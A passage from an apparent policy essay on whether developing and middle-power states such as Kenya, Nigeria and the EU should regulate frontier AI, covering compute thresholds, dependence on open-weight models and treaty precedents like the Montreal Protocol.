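His advice suits the dangers from downloaded models, local fraud and accidents, because a rule on developers either comes too late or doesn't reach the people causing the harm. He also makes a good argument that a government that can't regulate the models has more reason to pay for defences, and that other countries can benefit from the defensive technology it develops.

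The advice is much riskier for closed models if the EU follows it too. Leicht writes about middle powers, a group that ranges from the EU's largest members to much smaller economies. The world loses very little if Kenya gives up on regulating American developers, but if the EU does, the main binding duties left will be those in South Korea and a few American states, and Congress may override the state laws. Everyone would then rely on the United States for a best-shot good, the kind that countries are most likely to neglect.

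Leicht was also writing in January, before the European Commission could enforce its rules on these models. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November don't refute him, because asking questions is easy. A fine that survived American pressure would be much better evidence against him.

#### Regional priorities

Okolo and Raji are more concerned with who decides what AI rules are for. They argue that Western governments and companies set the rules, while developing countries depend on systems that are trained mostly on Western data and often fit local conditions badly. They see national and regional strategies as a way to give local priorities more weight.

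The language tests support part of their argument, since a safety test in English can miss failures that matter in Kenya. Regional rules could also stop neighbouring states from weakening their security requirements to compete for data centres. But a regional strategy can't change what a closed model learned in training unless the developer is unwilling to lose that region's market, and the African Union's strategy doesn't attempt to change it.

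Replying to Leicht, Oladimeji argues that countries like Nigeria have almost no representation where others make decisions about AI, and that they have to join the discussion before they can choose between global and national priorities. Kenya's place in the evaluation network is a small example of what participation can achieve. Its testers helped examine models in Swahili, which a network of only rich countries might have left out.

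#### Compute thresholds and dependence

Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that compute thresholds harm the Global South by keeping local companies out of the market and forcing its countries to depend on software and computing services from the Global North.

This objection is stronger against export controls, such as the Biden administration's caps on chips, than against safety duties. A safety law with a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts almost every company in a developing state. A Nigerian company that trained a model above the threshold would already have spent heavily on computing, so the cost of safety tests would probably not keep it out of the market.

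Gupta and Reddie also point out that thresholds miss dangerous systems that need little computing power. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and foreign companies sell surveillance tools to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. These tools may be a more immediate danger to a protester there than any frontier model. A frontier-risk provision doesn't address them, so states need other rules for surveillance whether or not they adopt a compute threshold.

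The worry about dependence is most serious for open-weight models. AISI notes that users can run these models privately, adapt them and keep using them without fear that the provider will withdraw them. They can also be much cheaper: one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost roughly $85 to run with a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help both attackers and a start-up in Nairobi. If China or the United States stopped its developers from publishing dangerous models, Kenya would be safer but more dependent on foreign companies' servers, a conflict that none of the positions in this dispute removes.

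#### Weak laws as the base for a treaty

Some advocates of wider adoption accept that the first laws will be weak but hope that a treaty can build on them. In support, Blomquist and colleagues note that national or regional rules on nuclear power, aviation and food safety came first and later contributed to international standards. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* similarly argues for starting with narrow steps, such as a common definition of a critical incident and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

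These precedents are weaker evidence about states that host no developer. Blomquist and colleagues, for example, describe American nuclear safety reforms after the Three Mile Island accident, but the United States had reactors to regulate, whereas Kenya has no frontier developer. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for the United States and China at present. The United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it could regulate its own companies, and China can't accept inspections of confidential models. More laws in importing states would not change either position.

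The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more useful precedent for importers. As Anomaly explains, its members imposed trade sanctions on outsiders once enough countries had signed, so each new member made it more expensive to stay out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change put limits on only 38 wealthy countries and none on more than 150 others. Members of an AI treaty could similarly close their markets to untested models. The pressure would depend on the combined size of those markets, so even small importers would add to it.

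But Anomaly also points out that the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol had fairly cheap and effective substitutes. A state that shut out the leading AI models might have to accept worse ones, so the threat would be harder to carry out. Open-weight models could make it easier, but they would bring the dangers the treaty was supposed to prevent.

Weak laws could contribute sooner by collecting information. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They treat these figures as a sign of a trend, not a complete count. The sum rule applies here because even an office with three staff can add cases that nobody else has, provided it uses the same definition of an incident as other states.

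This information could also prepare states for a treaty. According to research summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House expects meaningful coordination to become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. A small incident office that already shares its data would be such an institution.
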